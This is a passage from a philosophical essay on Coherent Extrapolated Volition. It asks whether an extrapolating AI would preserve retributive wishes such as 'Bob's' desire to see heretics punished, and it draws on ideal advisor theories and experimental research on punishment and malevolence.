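Cederborg replied that Bob does not hold claims 2, 3 or 5. Bob holds claims 1 and 4 as values, not beliefs, and the thought experiment would work without claim 4. Bob judges the AI unethical simply because it fails to punish Dave, without applying a general rule about moral requirements. Cederborg thought this made Bob's attitude both more common and more stable than the critic's version, because it has no intermediate steps for reflection to overturn.

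This is a good answer to anyone who expects to find a faulty inference in Bob's reasoning. His verdict is still open to some corrections, because it depends on Dave being a heretic and on the AI having been able to punish him. The critic tried to exploit the second condition by suggesting that the powerful AI could create a successor that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to do it. Cederborg answered that Bob would blame the first AI, because creating such a successor is morally equivalent to leaving Dave unpunished. Most people would likewise blame a prison guard who left the doors unlocked by handing his shift to a man without keys.

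### Tests that separate the kinds

The most direct test is to hold all consequences fixed and see whether the preference remains. Suppose the cleric compares two towns with the same harvest, the same amount of crime and the same future, which differ only in whether the heretics suffered. He prefers the town where they didn't suffer, while his neighbour prefers the one where they did.

Bob's preference has to be tested with a different pair of worlds. A lenient AI is in charge in one, and there is no AI in the other, but by an extraordinary coincidence everyone lives exactly the same life in both. Cederborg's description implies that Bob would still prefer the world without the AI. If so, he is not objecting to its effects on anyone.

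An older test, from the tradition of the philosopher G. E. Moore, is to consider whether a universe containing only the state in question would be good. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) associates this test with a strict view of intrinsic goodness. The test fails for conditional preferences. A believer in retribution may want heretics punished for no further purpose, yet not be pleased by a universe that contained only Dave's pain and no heresy. Hurka also describes a less strict view, on which a state's own goodness may depend on its relations to other things. To test Bob fairly, the imagined universe would have to include Dave's heresy and an AI able to punish it, but leave out whatever might happen afterwards.

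Another test is to offer a substitute. Suppose a prayer would protect the harvest as reliably as punishment, without causing suffering. The cleric values the prayer at 0.6 × 100 = 60 and punishment at 40, so he switches. The neighbour values the prayer at 60 and punishment at 70, so he keeps punishing, much as the buyer of the mink coat refuses the parka.

A related test is whether a person still regrets not getting what they wanted once the supposed goal has been reached. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), from the same philosophy blog, gives the example of a prisoner who wanted a hacksaw in order to escape. If he gets out without one, he feels no frustration at never having had it. After a good harvest, the cleric would likewise feel no frustration that the punishment never happened, but the neighbour would still feel that something had been left undone.

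Preferences also differ in whether a person wants the world to be a certain way or only wants to stop being troubled by it. Someone who hates the thought of heretics at large might accept a drug that made him forget them. A Bob who wants every heretic in existence punished, including those he knows nothing about, would refuse it. Cederborg attributed this preference to the fanatics in an earlier discussion on LessWrong, and said that deleting all heretics from their memories would therefore not solve the problem.

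### Mixed motives and mistaken reports

These tests assume that people can answer hypothetical questions accurately, which they often can't. A cleric asked to suppose that punishment has no effect on the harvest may still half-believe that it does, and his answer will then make his preference look fundamental when it is not. Experiments that try to separate retribution from deterrence have the same problem.

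People also give respectable reasons for wishes that have other causes. Yudkowsky's Fred said that he wanted to kill Steve to protect others, but he hated Steve. The cleric's neighbour could easily cite the harvest as the cleric does, because concern for the harvest sounds better than a liking for retribution, and he might believe what he said. Conversely, someone may declare that heretics deserve hell because his friends say so, then lose interest when punishment becomes a real possibility. Cederborg conceded that not everyone who says such things means them.

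Cederborg offered private diaries as evidence that some people do. The diarists worried at length about whether they deserved hell, and took for granted that a heretic would deserve it. A diary is less likely than a sermon to be written for an audience, though he admitted that other people sometimes read a diary while its writer is alive.

Feelings and attention are further evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a desire tends to affect how a person acts, feels and thinks, so if Nora desires tea, she will usually make some, and will feel the urge for it if she can't. If a man who claims to care only about the harvest keeps thinking about Dave after the barns are full, he probably cares about more than the harvest. An AI that could inspect his mind would have much better evidence of what he feels and thinks about than his neighbours do.

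Even such an AI might not find a settled answer. *Theorizing about Desire* reports the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that many apparently conditional desires, such as a child's wish to be a fireman when he grows up, are unconditional desires that nobody has thought through. Similarly, an adult who wants heretics punished may never have considered whether he would still want this if it did no good, and his answer may depend on how someone first puts the question to him.

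The AI would then have to decide how to classify his preference. If it treats an instrumental preference as fundamental, it preserves a mistake that the man would have been glad to have corrected. Treating a fundamental preference as instrumental removes one of his values, and the AI records the change as the correction of a factual error.

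## Whether a fully informed and coherent person could still want cruelty

Suppose the AI correctly finds that Bob wants heretics punished for its own sake, that the wish rests on no false belief about harvests or hell, and that he does not regret having it. Some philosophers think this preference would still disappear if Bob knew everything relevant and his desires were coherent, while others think it could survive. Both sides agree that better information corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants, but they disagree about whether information and coherence also limit what a person can want for its own sake.

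### Informed selves and ideal advisors

The idea of consulting a better-informed version of a person is older than CEV. In 1874 the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Several philosophers ask instead what the informed person would advise the ordinary one to do, since the two have different needs. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended this family of theories as a promising approach to machine ethics, and Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea from Sidgwick to CEV.

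Peter Railton's version (1986) identifies a person's good with what he would "want himself to want" if he knew himself and his circumstances fully and vividly and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so an informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want water.

An informed Bob might likewise want the actual Bob to stop brooding about heretics, because it makes him miserable. But the informed Bob could think that the actual Bob would be happier without his objection to a lenient AI and still think the objection is right, because it wasn't a claim about Bob's own good. Railton defined moral rightness separately from a person's good, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, and he accepted that a rational person might have no reason to care about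 it.

Richard Brandt offered a mechanism that might remove the objection. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at the right moments, without anyone praising or blaming him. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this treatment. He relied on the psychology of conditioning. A boy bitten by one dog may fear all dogs, and the fear should fade if he keeps picturing how most dogs behave.

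Brandt thought that desires people absorb from the attitudes around them, instead of from experience, were often mistaken in this way. If Bob's parents grimaced whenever they mentioned heretics, picturing Dave's ordinary, harmless life might weaken the association. Whether it would is a question for psychology. If Bob's hostility survived the treatment, Brandt would have to call it rational under his own definition.

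The treatment could also remove desires that nobody considers mistaken. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on in his friends' stomachs might no longer want to have dinner with them. So losing a desire after vivid exposure doesn't prove that the desire was mistaken.

### The argument for convergence

Michael Smith made the more ambitious claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to do it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. For Smith, deliberation includes looking for general desires that would explain and unify the specific ones, and dropping desires that do not fit.

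The argument from there to convergence has three steps:

1. When people argue about what there is reason to do in some situation, they assume that the question has one answer for all of them.
2. What there is reason to do is what fully rational people would want done in that situation.
3. So if there are reasons of the kind people argue about, all fully rational people would want the same things done there, whatever each of them wanted at the start.

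The conclusion depends on convergence. Smith thought the moral agreement people have already reached through argument gave some reason to expect it, and he accepted that without convergence there would be no moral facts of the kind people suppose. If Bob stayed hostile after perfect deliberation, that would therefore be evidence against the moral facts Smith defended.

Smith's method of unifying desires would not obviously change what Bob wants. Bob wants innocent people left unharmed and heretics punished. He could adopt the general desire that nobody should suffer, and stop wanting heretics punished. But he could instead adopt the general desire that everyone should get what they deserve, which is no less general, explains both of his specific desires, and lets him keep them.

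In a later paper, *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013), Smith tried to derive particular desires from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent must be able to learn about the world and act on her desires. Both take time, so she depends on her later self not to sabotage her, and she must want not to interfere with her own future exercise of reason. Smith argued that there is no relevant difference between her later self and other people, so she must also want not to interfere with other people's exercise of reason, as torturing Dave plainly would.

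If the argument works, coherence rules out some cruelty. The argument's weakest step is the one from a later self to other people. An agent needs her later self to finish what she starts, but she doesn't need a stranger in the same way. Bob could also accept that Dave's capacity to reason deserves respect and claim, as Kant did about criminals, that punishment respects it by holding Dave responsible for what he chose.

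### Caligula and the coherent eccentrics

David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a crueller example, an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, who aims to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows the facts, has no conflicting goals and never chooses poor means, so it is hard to find a mistake he is making.

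The mathematics of choice doesn't help to find an inconsistency in wanting cruelty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The first two conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles and that his preferences don't run in a circle. The third is that mixing two gambles with equal chances of the same third one doesn't change which he prefers. The fourth is that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

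If a kind person satisfies all four conditions, so does a person with exactly the opposite preferences, since any circle in his preferences would be a circle in hers, run backwards. If she gives a utility of 10 to sparing Dave, 4 to fining him and −50 to torturing him, he gives −10, −4 and 50. Coherence in this formal sense therefore cannot favour kindness over cruelty. Anyone who expects coherence to remove cruelty needs a richer notion of it, such as Smith's.

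Walden describes the general dispute as one about two possible grounds for saying that someone acts correctly. One is practical reason as such, a capacity that every agent shares. Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that this capacity alone commits everyone to certain moral requirements. The other ground is what Sharon Street calls our "contingently given, evaluative starting points". Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his starting values, given the facts, and that valuing something does not by itself commit him to any particular values. On this view, an ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people.

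Most readers find that hard to accept, and Street responded to them in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to a character Derek Parfit invented, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought him plainly irrational. Street replied that such characters seem irrational partly because we have not imagined them in detail.

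*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a philosophy blog post, describes her two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday, and he wakes to an agonising operation that his earlier self arranged. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost like different people. In the other, he stays indifferent on Tuesdays as well and hardly suffers, like a monk who detaches himself from the heat of burning coals.

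The post argues that the detached man, whom Street names Indy, does not really care about the calendar. Locked in a dungeon, he could notice that pain no longer bothered him and infer that it was Tuesday, so he may be responding to a difference in how pain feels. The post therefore has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, while brainwashed to believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

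This restores the intuition that something is wrong with the man, but doesn't identify his mistake. To identify it, Parfit needs a further premise, that fundamental preferences must not rest on arbitrary distinctions. Bob's preference may satisfy even this premise, because Bob connects heresy with loyalty, God and what people deserve, while the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday has no connection with anything else the man values. Bob also differs from Caligula, because he wants people to suffer only when he thinks they have earned it, and he would not call it cruelty.

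Street's position is compatible with optimism about actual people. An ideally coherent Caligula would be almost an alien, whereas a cruel man usually has other values that count against his cruelty. If Bob loves his daughter and admires mercy in others, he may have reason by his own standards to spare Dave. A coherent fanatic is possible, but we would need evidence about real people to estimate how many would become one.

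Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs a theory of meaning to explain what people mean when they call Caligula wrong, if he has conclusive reason to do what he does. An AI that predicts Bob's preferences doesn't need such a theory, because it only needs to know what Bob would want.

### Is there one fully informed Bob?

The arguments so far assume that Bob would want something definite if he knew everything. David Velleman questioned this in a 1988 paper on Brandt. People learn facts in some form, such as a sentence, a picture or a story, and the form affects what they want. A film of Dave's punishment might horrify Bob, while an equally accurate and vivid account in the style of a psalm might move him to approve. Requiring that the facts be presented vividly therefore does not determine which version Bob receives.

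Connie Rosati (1995), who gave ideal advisor theories their name, argued that people with different characters experience the same life differently. To know what Dave's life is like from the inside, Bob would have to stop feeling revulsion at heresy for a while. Someone who could appreciate every life would need incompatible traits. Even if such a person were possible, it is unclear why the actual Bob should take his advice.

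David Sobel (1994) made four related objections, which Muehlhauser and Williamson apply to the extrapolation of a single person. The first is that Bob's outlook changes over time, so there is an informed Bob for each moment of his life, and they may disagree. The second and third concern a procedure in which Bob lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. A Bob who remembers life as an inquisitor may be unable to fairly judge the life he enjoyed as a heretic, and recovering so many lives at once might drive him mad. The last is that a nearly perfect Bob might see his ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that his ordinary self would be better off dead.

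A comment on the paper suggests that this last judgment may come from loss aversion, since people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The AI could correct for that by having the informed self judge outcomes directly, instead of as losses relative to his own condition.

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament, following an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of Bob, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. This lets them settle their disagreements without forgetting anything. The parliament does not clearly answer Sobel's last objection. No member will have lived every life, and if most paths lead to madness, randomly chosen members could produce what the paper calls "a vote by the mad".

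For Bob, the difficulty with the parliament is choosing a voting rule, because the result depends on that rule and isn't simply what he would want if he were better informed. Suppose 70 of his 100 versions forgive Dave and 30 want him punished. Under majority rule, Bob no longer objects to a lenient AI. If each version has a veto, he still objects. If votes are weighted by strength of feeling, the 30 may win.

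### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why a person's informed responses should count for more than his actual ones. If you want to know the time, you ask someone who is sober, has good eyesight and owns a reliable watch, because these conditions make her answer more likely to be right. Someone who believes in moral facts that are independent of us can defend ideal conditions in the same way. But many theories that appeal to ideal conditions hold that a person's responses are what make things valuable for him. There is then no independent fact that better conditions could help him discover, and Enoch doubted that these theories could justify favoring informed responses.

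Muehlhauser and Williamson answer that CEV is a method for finding out what people value, not a definition of value. An ideal advisor theory has to give the right answer in every case, while an AI only needs to be accurate enough to choose a good successor. This reply helps with Sobel's objections, since a method can be useful even if it makes some errors. It helps less with Enoch's question, because the method can only work if there is a fact about what people value for it to find.

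Fred already wants the diamond, so the AI only has to find out which box contains it. If Bob becomes merciful after a thousand simulated years, it is harder to say what the AI has found out. His mercy might be evidence of a moral fact, if such facts exist, or of something he already valued more than punishment. If it is neither, the AI has learned only that a certain process makes Bob merciful.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, presses the same difficulty. If a person had a slot in his brain in which his utility function was written, an AI could simply read it, and idealisation would add nothing except better means. Human values are a tangle, so the procedure has to settle what they are as well as find them. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure, and finds problems with each:

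- The designers could choose without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the most appealing choice, but it does not settle how to weigh conflicting values.
- They could use the procedure the person now favours. But he may be undecided about it or come to regret it, and it is unclear why his views about procedures should overrule his other values.
- They could use the procedure he would favour after idealisation. But a procedure that brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could easily leave him grateful for it.

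Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He calls it brainwashing, though after reading it he would say that he had seen the truth. Bob might see a moving case for mercy the same way. He would endorse having heard it once it had made him merciful, but he would equally endorse a different education that had made him an inquisitor.

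Carlsmith ends by treating idealised selves as possible advisors whom a person may follow or not. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. By the same reasoning, Bob could reject a forgiving self without making a mistake. One reader added that reflection offers the most to people who are unsure of their values, and that people with firm convictions also have something to lose. Bob's convictions are very firm, but CEV acts on the extrapolated Bob, so it would need a reason that the actual Bob could recognise for overriding him.

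### Doubts about convergence among many people

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what is good and feel moved to act on it. Their doubts apply whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people may find the true morality alien, and they might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it because they would then have to care. If there are no such facts, there is no single view for different people's reflection to converge on.

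The essay gives several reasons not to rely on today's agreement. People agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any goal. People also conform because it benefits them. The president of the Mormon Church received a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, people have reflected very little so far, so their views could still diverge. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, whatever directions they take, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

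Advanced AI could let everyone run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to remove factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, but they do not expect people to agree if they have different starting points and reflect in different ways. Many people would also ignore the result. For example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner may suspect that after endless ethical reflection he would conclude that he should spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

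These arguments concern a much more demanding kind of agreement than Bob's case requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very few possible futures are nearly ideal, so a future that one utilitarian considers nearly ideal could fall well short for another who disagrees about which experiences are best or which kinds of brain produce happiness most efficiently. People could disagree about all of that and still all stop wanting to punish heretics. Carlsmith, despite his doubts, thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats. The essay does count against the view that reflection automatically makes people kinder. Anyone who holds that view needs to identify something in human minds that would make reflection have this effect.

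Moorhouse took a milder tone in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 exchange with readers of the essays. He listed several hopeful positions he considered coherent, including trusting that the future will converge on whatever is ultimately valuable, or will come close enough to one's own idealised reflection. He thought these views were less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

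One reader in the thread preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea, whose crew should look for better waters even if they never reach the ideal island. This more modest aim suits CEV, which needs agreement only on some things. But Bob would still object, because he opposes any lenient AI determining the future, however modest its improvements.

### Would shared experience change Bob?

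The critic in the LessWrong exchange gave a reason to expect at least some convergence. He thought he differed morally from other people largely because of his experiences, including what he had learned and thought about. If extrapolation gave everyone the same knowledge and enough time to reflect, he argued, only genes and the order in which people learned things would still cause differences. He expected this to reduce moral variation among billions of people, but he did not claim that it must change Bob.

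Whether extrapolation would bring people's views together depends on how new experience changes old views. Suppose we score each person's view from 0 (mercy) to 100 (punishment), and each simulated year moves everyone 10% of the remaining distance towards the position that the shared evidence supports. If Bob starts at 100 and Dave at 0, they are about half a point apart after 50 years, because 100 × 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.5.

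Suppose instead that people trust the arguments nearest to what they already think. Each year, anyone above 50 moves 10% of the way towards 100, and anyone below 50 moves 10% of the way towards 0. However long Bob and Dave hear the same arguments, they stay 100 points apart. The critic's argument depends on something like the first pattern. The experiences that made Bob devout remain when new ones are added, and they affect how he takes the new ones.

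If one objector can block the AI, even a large fall in moral variation would not be enough. Everyone with values like Bob's would have to change, including those whose genes or early education make them least likely to change.

### Would moral truth change him?

The commenter who gave beliefs like Bob's a 20% chance of not surviving extrapolation cited moral realism and coherence arguments as examples of what might change them. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. The commenter accepted that Bob might find his extrapolated beliefs horrific, and considered this a risk of every version of CEV.

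Cederborg did not see what effect coherence arguments would have on Bob, who prefers an AI that punishes Dave to no AI, and no AI to an AI that spares Dave. Carlsmith's example of incoherence is Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays each time to swap her holiday tickets. Nobody could exploit Bob in this way, because his preferences don't form a cycle. To change him, a coherence argument would have to show that his wish to have Dave punished conflicts with something he values more.

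Cederborg thought that, with one exception, Bob could learn of an objectively correct morality and still keep his own values. Bob might change them if he strongly wanted to follow the correct morality, whatever it turned out to be.

Forethought makes the reply more precise by distinguishing two ways of wanting the good. Alice may want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but keep helping them even if she learns that something else is better. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de re*. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and so would change her behaviour if she learned this. That is wanting the good *de dicto*. Cederborg needs a Bob whose desire to see heretics punished is *de re*. Many devout people would instead say that they want to do what is truly right, or what God truly commands, and that they punish heretics because they believe this is it. Cederborg's reply allows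 that a moral discovery could change such people.

Coming to believe that punishing Dave is wrong might also change a Bob who lacks the general desire to do what is right. According to internalism, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation against it, so this Bob would be at least somewhat reluctant, though his other values might outweigh his reluctance. According to externalism, he could accept the belief and feel no reluctance. Forethought's point about people who avoid unwelcome moral knowledge has less force here, because CEV gives Bob the knowledge anyway, unless the AI respects a wish not to have it.

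An objective morality would not necessarily support Dave's view either. Kant held that a society about to disband should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though the execution could no longer protect anyone. If Kant was right about what wrongdoers deserve, full knowledge would confirm Bob's general principle, and the only remaining question would be whether heresy deserves punishment.

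CEV's background theory of morality makes a correction from outside less likely. According to Arbital, what is right, for a given speaker, is what that speaker's mind would want after extrapolation, and humans probably do not all have the same implicit moral questions in mind. On this theory, Bob can be mistaken about what is right because he can be mistaken about what his extrapolated self would want. But if that self still wants heretics punished, there is no further moral fact that would make him wrong.

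Realism would remove Bob's preference only if several things were all true. In an invented example, the probability is 0.5 that objective moral facts exist, 0.8 that they condemn punishing heretics if they exist, 0.9 that extrapolation would discover this, and 0.5 that the discovery would change what Bob wants. The chance that Bob's preference would be removed is then 0.18, close to the commenter's 20%. Even if the discovery changed Bob, another person who wants heretics punished whatever the moral facts are could still object.

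## What experiments show about punitive and absolute values

Psychologists cannot extrapolate anyone's preferences, but they can change what a punishment would achieve, or what people believe about the offender, and see whether people still want him punished. Someone like the cleric, who punishes only to save the harvest, should no longer want punishment once it serves no purpose, while someone like his neighbour should still want it.

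### Punishment that achieves nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes an offender who can now support himself without crime, so nobody needs to lock him up to stop him reoffending. He regularly visits a prison to be filmed in prison clothes, which deters others, and spends the rest of his time relaxing on a tropical island. Many people still see some reason to want him punished, although this arrangement already provides the usual benefits of punishment.

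Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, tested a similar idea with more ordinary crimes. In two experiments, the first with 54 university students, participants chose punishments for offenders in written cases that varied in how serious the crime was and how likely the offender was to commit similar crimes again. Participants punished serious crimes more harshly, but the risk of reoffending made no difference to their sentences. If they had wanted prison mainly to protect the public, that risk should have mattered a great deal.

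The same psychologists, including Kevin Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith who wrote about idealised values), then studied deterrence. Someone who wants to deter crime should care how often criminals are caught. If a theft gains £100 and the police catch half of thieves, the fine must exceed £200 to make stealing unprofitable on average. If they catch one thief in ten, it must exceed £1,000.

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, found that people punish according to what offenders deserve rather than to deter crime. The 336 participants in their first study responded strongly to the seriousness of the offence and hardly at all to how common it was or how likely the police were to detect it. A second study, with 329 participants, supported the same account. In a third, 351 people said they strongly favoured deterrence, but the sentences they chose seemed to depend only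 on what the offender deserved.

Kevin Carlsmith found this gap between words and actions again in later work. In Science News' *Why people punish*, he says of a study of mock jurors that "people don't seem to know why they punish". *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples. People supported laws based on deterrence when he described them in the abstract, but rejected their consequences. An AI that accepted people's stated reasons would therefore classify many retributive preferences as instrumental, and would wrongly expect better information about crime to remove them.

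These studies are not conclusive, because people can aim to deter crime and do it badly. Few people have worked out how a fine should vary with the chance of being caught, and researchers may also be wrong about what deters crime. A participant who ignored detection rates might still have been trying to prevent crime.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, avoided this problem by letting people pay to punish someone who would never find out, and so could not learn anything from the punishment. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid anyway. How much people said they cared about deterrence matched how they behaved, but how much they said they cared about retribution did not. Some of them apparently wanted revenge without recognising it, or at least without admitting it.

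Experiments with hidden punishment may even understate the desire for retribution. In many revenge stories, such as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the avenger takes great trouble to make sure his enemy knows who ruined him and why. Someone who wants the offender to understand the punishment could refuse to pay for a hidden one and still want retribution for its own sake.

In *Punishment without reason*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2012) also tried to isolate retribution by ruling out the practical purposes of punishment. Participants still favoured punishing the offender.

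In other experiments, practical purposes did matter to some punishers. Tan and Xiao (2014), in *Third-Party Punishment*, used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A third party, either an individual or a group, could then punish the players. Groups punished more when the penalty could deter betrayal than when it could only be retributive, but individuals did not. Discussion may have led the groups to consider what a penalty was for. If so, simulated contact with other people in CEV could have a similar effect on people who have never considered the question.

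Krasnow et al. (2016) conclude that the human urge to punish those who mistreat others evolved to defend the punisher's own interests. When punishers did not know how an offender would treat them, they inferred it from how he had treated someone else, and this inference predicted whether they punished him. When they did know, they based their punishment on that instead.

An origin in self-interest does not make the preference instrumental now, as with the admirer of Princess Diana's dress. The finding still matters for extrapolation because it shows that punishment depends partly on a belief that could be wrong. If Bob's hostility to Dave comes from an unspoken expectation that Dave would betray him too, learning that Dave is trustworthy might reduce it.

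### What people believe about the offender

Darley and colleagues found one case in which participants did punish to prevent harm. When a brain tumour had caused an offender's violence, participants wanted to confine him so he could not hurt anyone else, and they stopped basing his punishment on what he deserved. Their desire for retribution seems to have depended on the offender being responsible for what he did.

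People might become less retributive in general if they were persuaded that nobody is responsible for anything. Shariff and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Free Will and Punishment*. In one experiment, some participants read a passage arguing that human behaviour has mechanical causes and that free will is an illusion. They then recommended a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. The case description said that treatment had almost eliminated the risk of his reoffending, so prison would mostly serve as retribution. Participants who had read the passage recommended about five years on average, while a comparison group recommended about ten.

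An average does not show how individuals responded. Every reader might have halved the punishment, or half of them might have cut it to zero while the rest left it unchanged. In the second case, the passage would have had no effect on the people most like Bob.

Later experiments cast doubt on the effect itself. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2017), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, weakened people's general belief in free will in several ways and found no effect on how much they blamed wrongdoers. Blame did change strongly when the experiments varied how much choice a particular wrongdoer seemed to have. This fits the case of the brain tumour. A proof that the universe is deterministic might leave Bob unmoved, but he might forgive Dave on learning that Dave was physically unable to believe the doctrine.

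*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The experiments weakened belief in free will by about 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that this affected anything else, including moral judgment and behaviour.

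The result could mean that the desire to punish does not depend on a general belief in free will, or that reading a short passage changes the belief too little to produce a detectable effect. If lowering the belief by one standard deviation lowered punishment by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment that lowered the belief by 0.29 standard deviations would lower punishment by only about 0.09. A researcher would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Extrapolation would replace a false belief completely, which no experiment has come close to doing.

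### Two figures from the exchange about Bob

In the LessWrong exchange, the critic of the Bob example came to accept that some people might want others to be worse off for its own sake. He quoted a survey in which over 16% of people said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked received two.

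Both figures come from *What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism and psychopathy. The essay analyses public results from a 16-statement questionnaire that measures the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

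| Statement | Answer counted | Strongly | Less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the cost of going to hell with them | Agree | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked received two | Agree | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | Disagree | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Find it hard to see someone suffer | Disagree | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

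The critic quoted the figures accurately, but they are weak evidence about preferences like Bob's. The statement about hell leaves out who would suffer and why, so people who agreed with it may have been thinking of anyone from a sister's murderer to an annoying neighbour. An atheist could agree without believing that anyone would suffer in hell, and many people use the phrase only to express anger.

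The statement about punches at least specifies a trade-off. If taking a punch lowers someone's utility by 1 unit, and he accepts it so that an enemy receives two, he values each punch the enemy receives at 0.5 or more. This is hostile, but he might refuse to take three punches for the same result. His answer does not suggest that his wish to see the enemy hurt outweighs every possible benefit.

*What is malevolence?* also acknowledges that the percentages are not adjusted for how well the respondents represent their countries, and that answers to a single statement are less reliable than a full scale designed to measure one trait. Some respondents were probably insincere, but the essay argues that people have more reason to hide such wishes than to exaggerate them. It also reports that about 12% of respondents to a 2021 German household survey said they take revenge when they suffer a serious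 wrong.

There is some experimental evidence that people can genuinely want to hurt others. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) gave participants the chance to blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. People who scored high on sadism were willing to do a boring task to earn that chance. According to Medical Xpress (2013), Buckels stressed that these people were not necessarily "serial killers or sexual deviants" but got some emotional benefit from others' suffering.

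Bob is neither a sadist in this sense nor a Caligula. Proof that Dave is innocent would give Bob a reason to spare him, but it might not give a sadist one.

People with cruel traits may dislike having them. *What is malevolence?* cites research by Sharpe and colleagues (2023), who asked people how likeable they found such traits. People with relatively high levels of the traits disliked them less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the scale on average. Many of them may therefore resemble Fred, who hates Steve and wishes he did not. The essay also describes people who endorse their own sadism, which would remain if they became more the people they wish to be. The average rating does not show how many such people there are.

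Circumstances may affect these traits too. According to ScienceAlert, a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found higher Dark Factor scores in countries and American states with worse social conditions. If bad conditions make people crueller, a simulated life in a better society might make them kinder. But the paper compares places, and the differences between them could have other causes. Even if bad conditions do make people crueller, an adult who grew up in them might not lose the trait after moving somewhere better.

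### Who would create hell?

A more relevant survey asked people about never-ending punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the results in an essay on movements that combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a readiness to use violence. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

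One statement was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". This comes close to testing whether people would still want eternal torture for the wicked if they stopped believing in hell.

Because people answer abstract questions carelessly, the researchers counted only participants who agreed with the statement, said separately that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Between 11% and 14% of participants gave all three answers in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

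A participant who clicked at random would have had only about a 4% chance of giving all three answers, given a 3/7 chance of agreeing, a 1/11 chance of choosing "forever" and a 99% chance of choosing at least 1%. But a careless participant who always chose the most extreme answer would have given all three. The essay also warns about translation, unrepresentative online samples and the difference between endorsing an abstract idea and acting on it.

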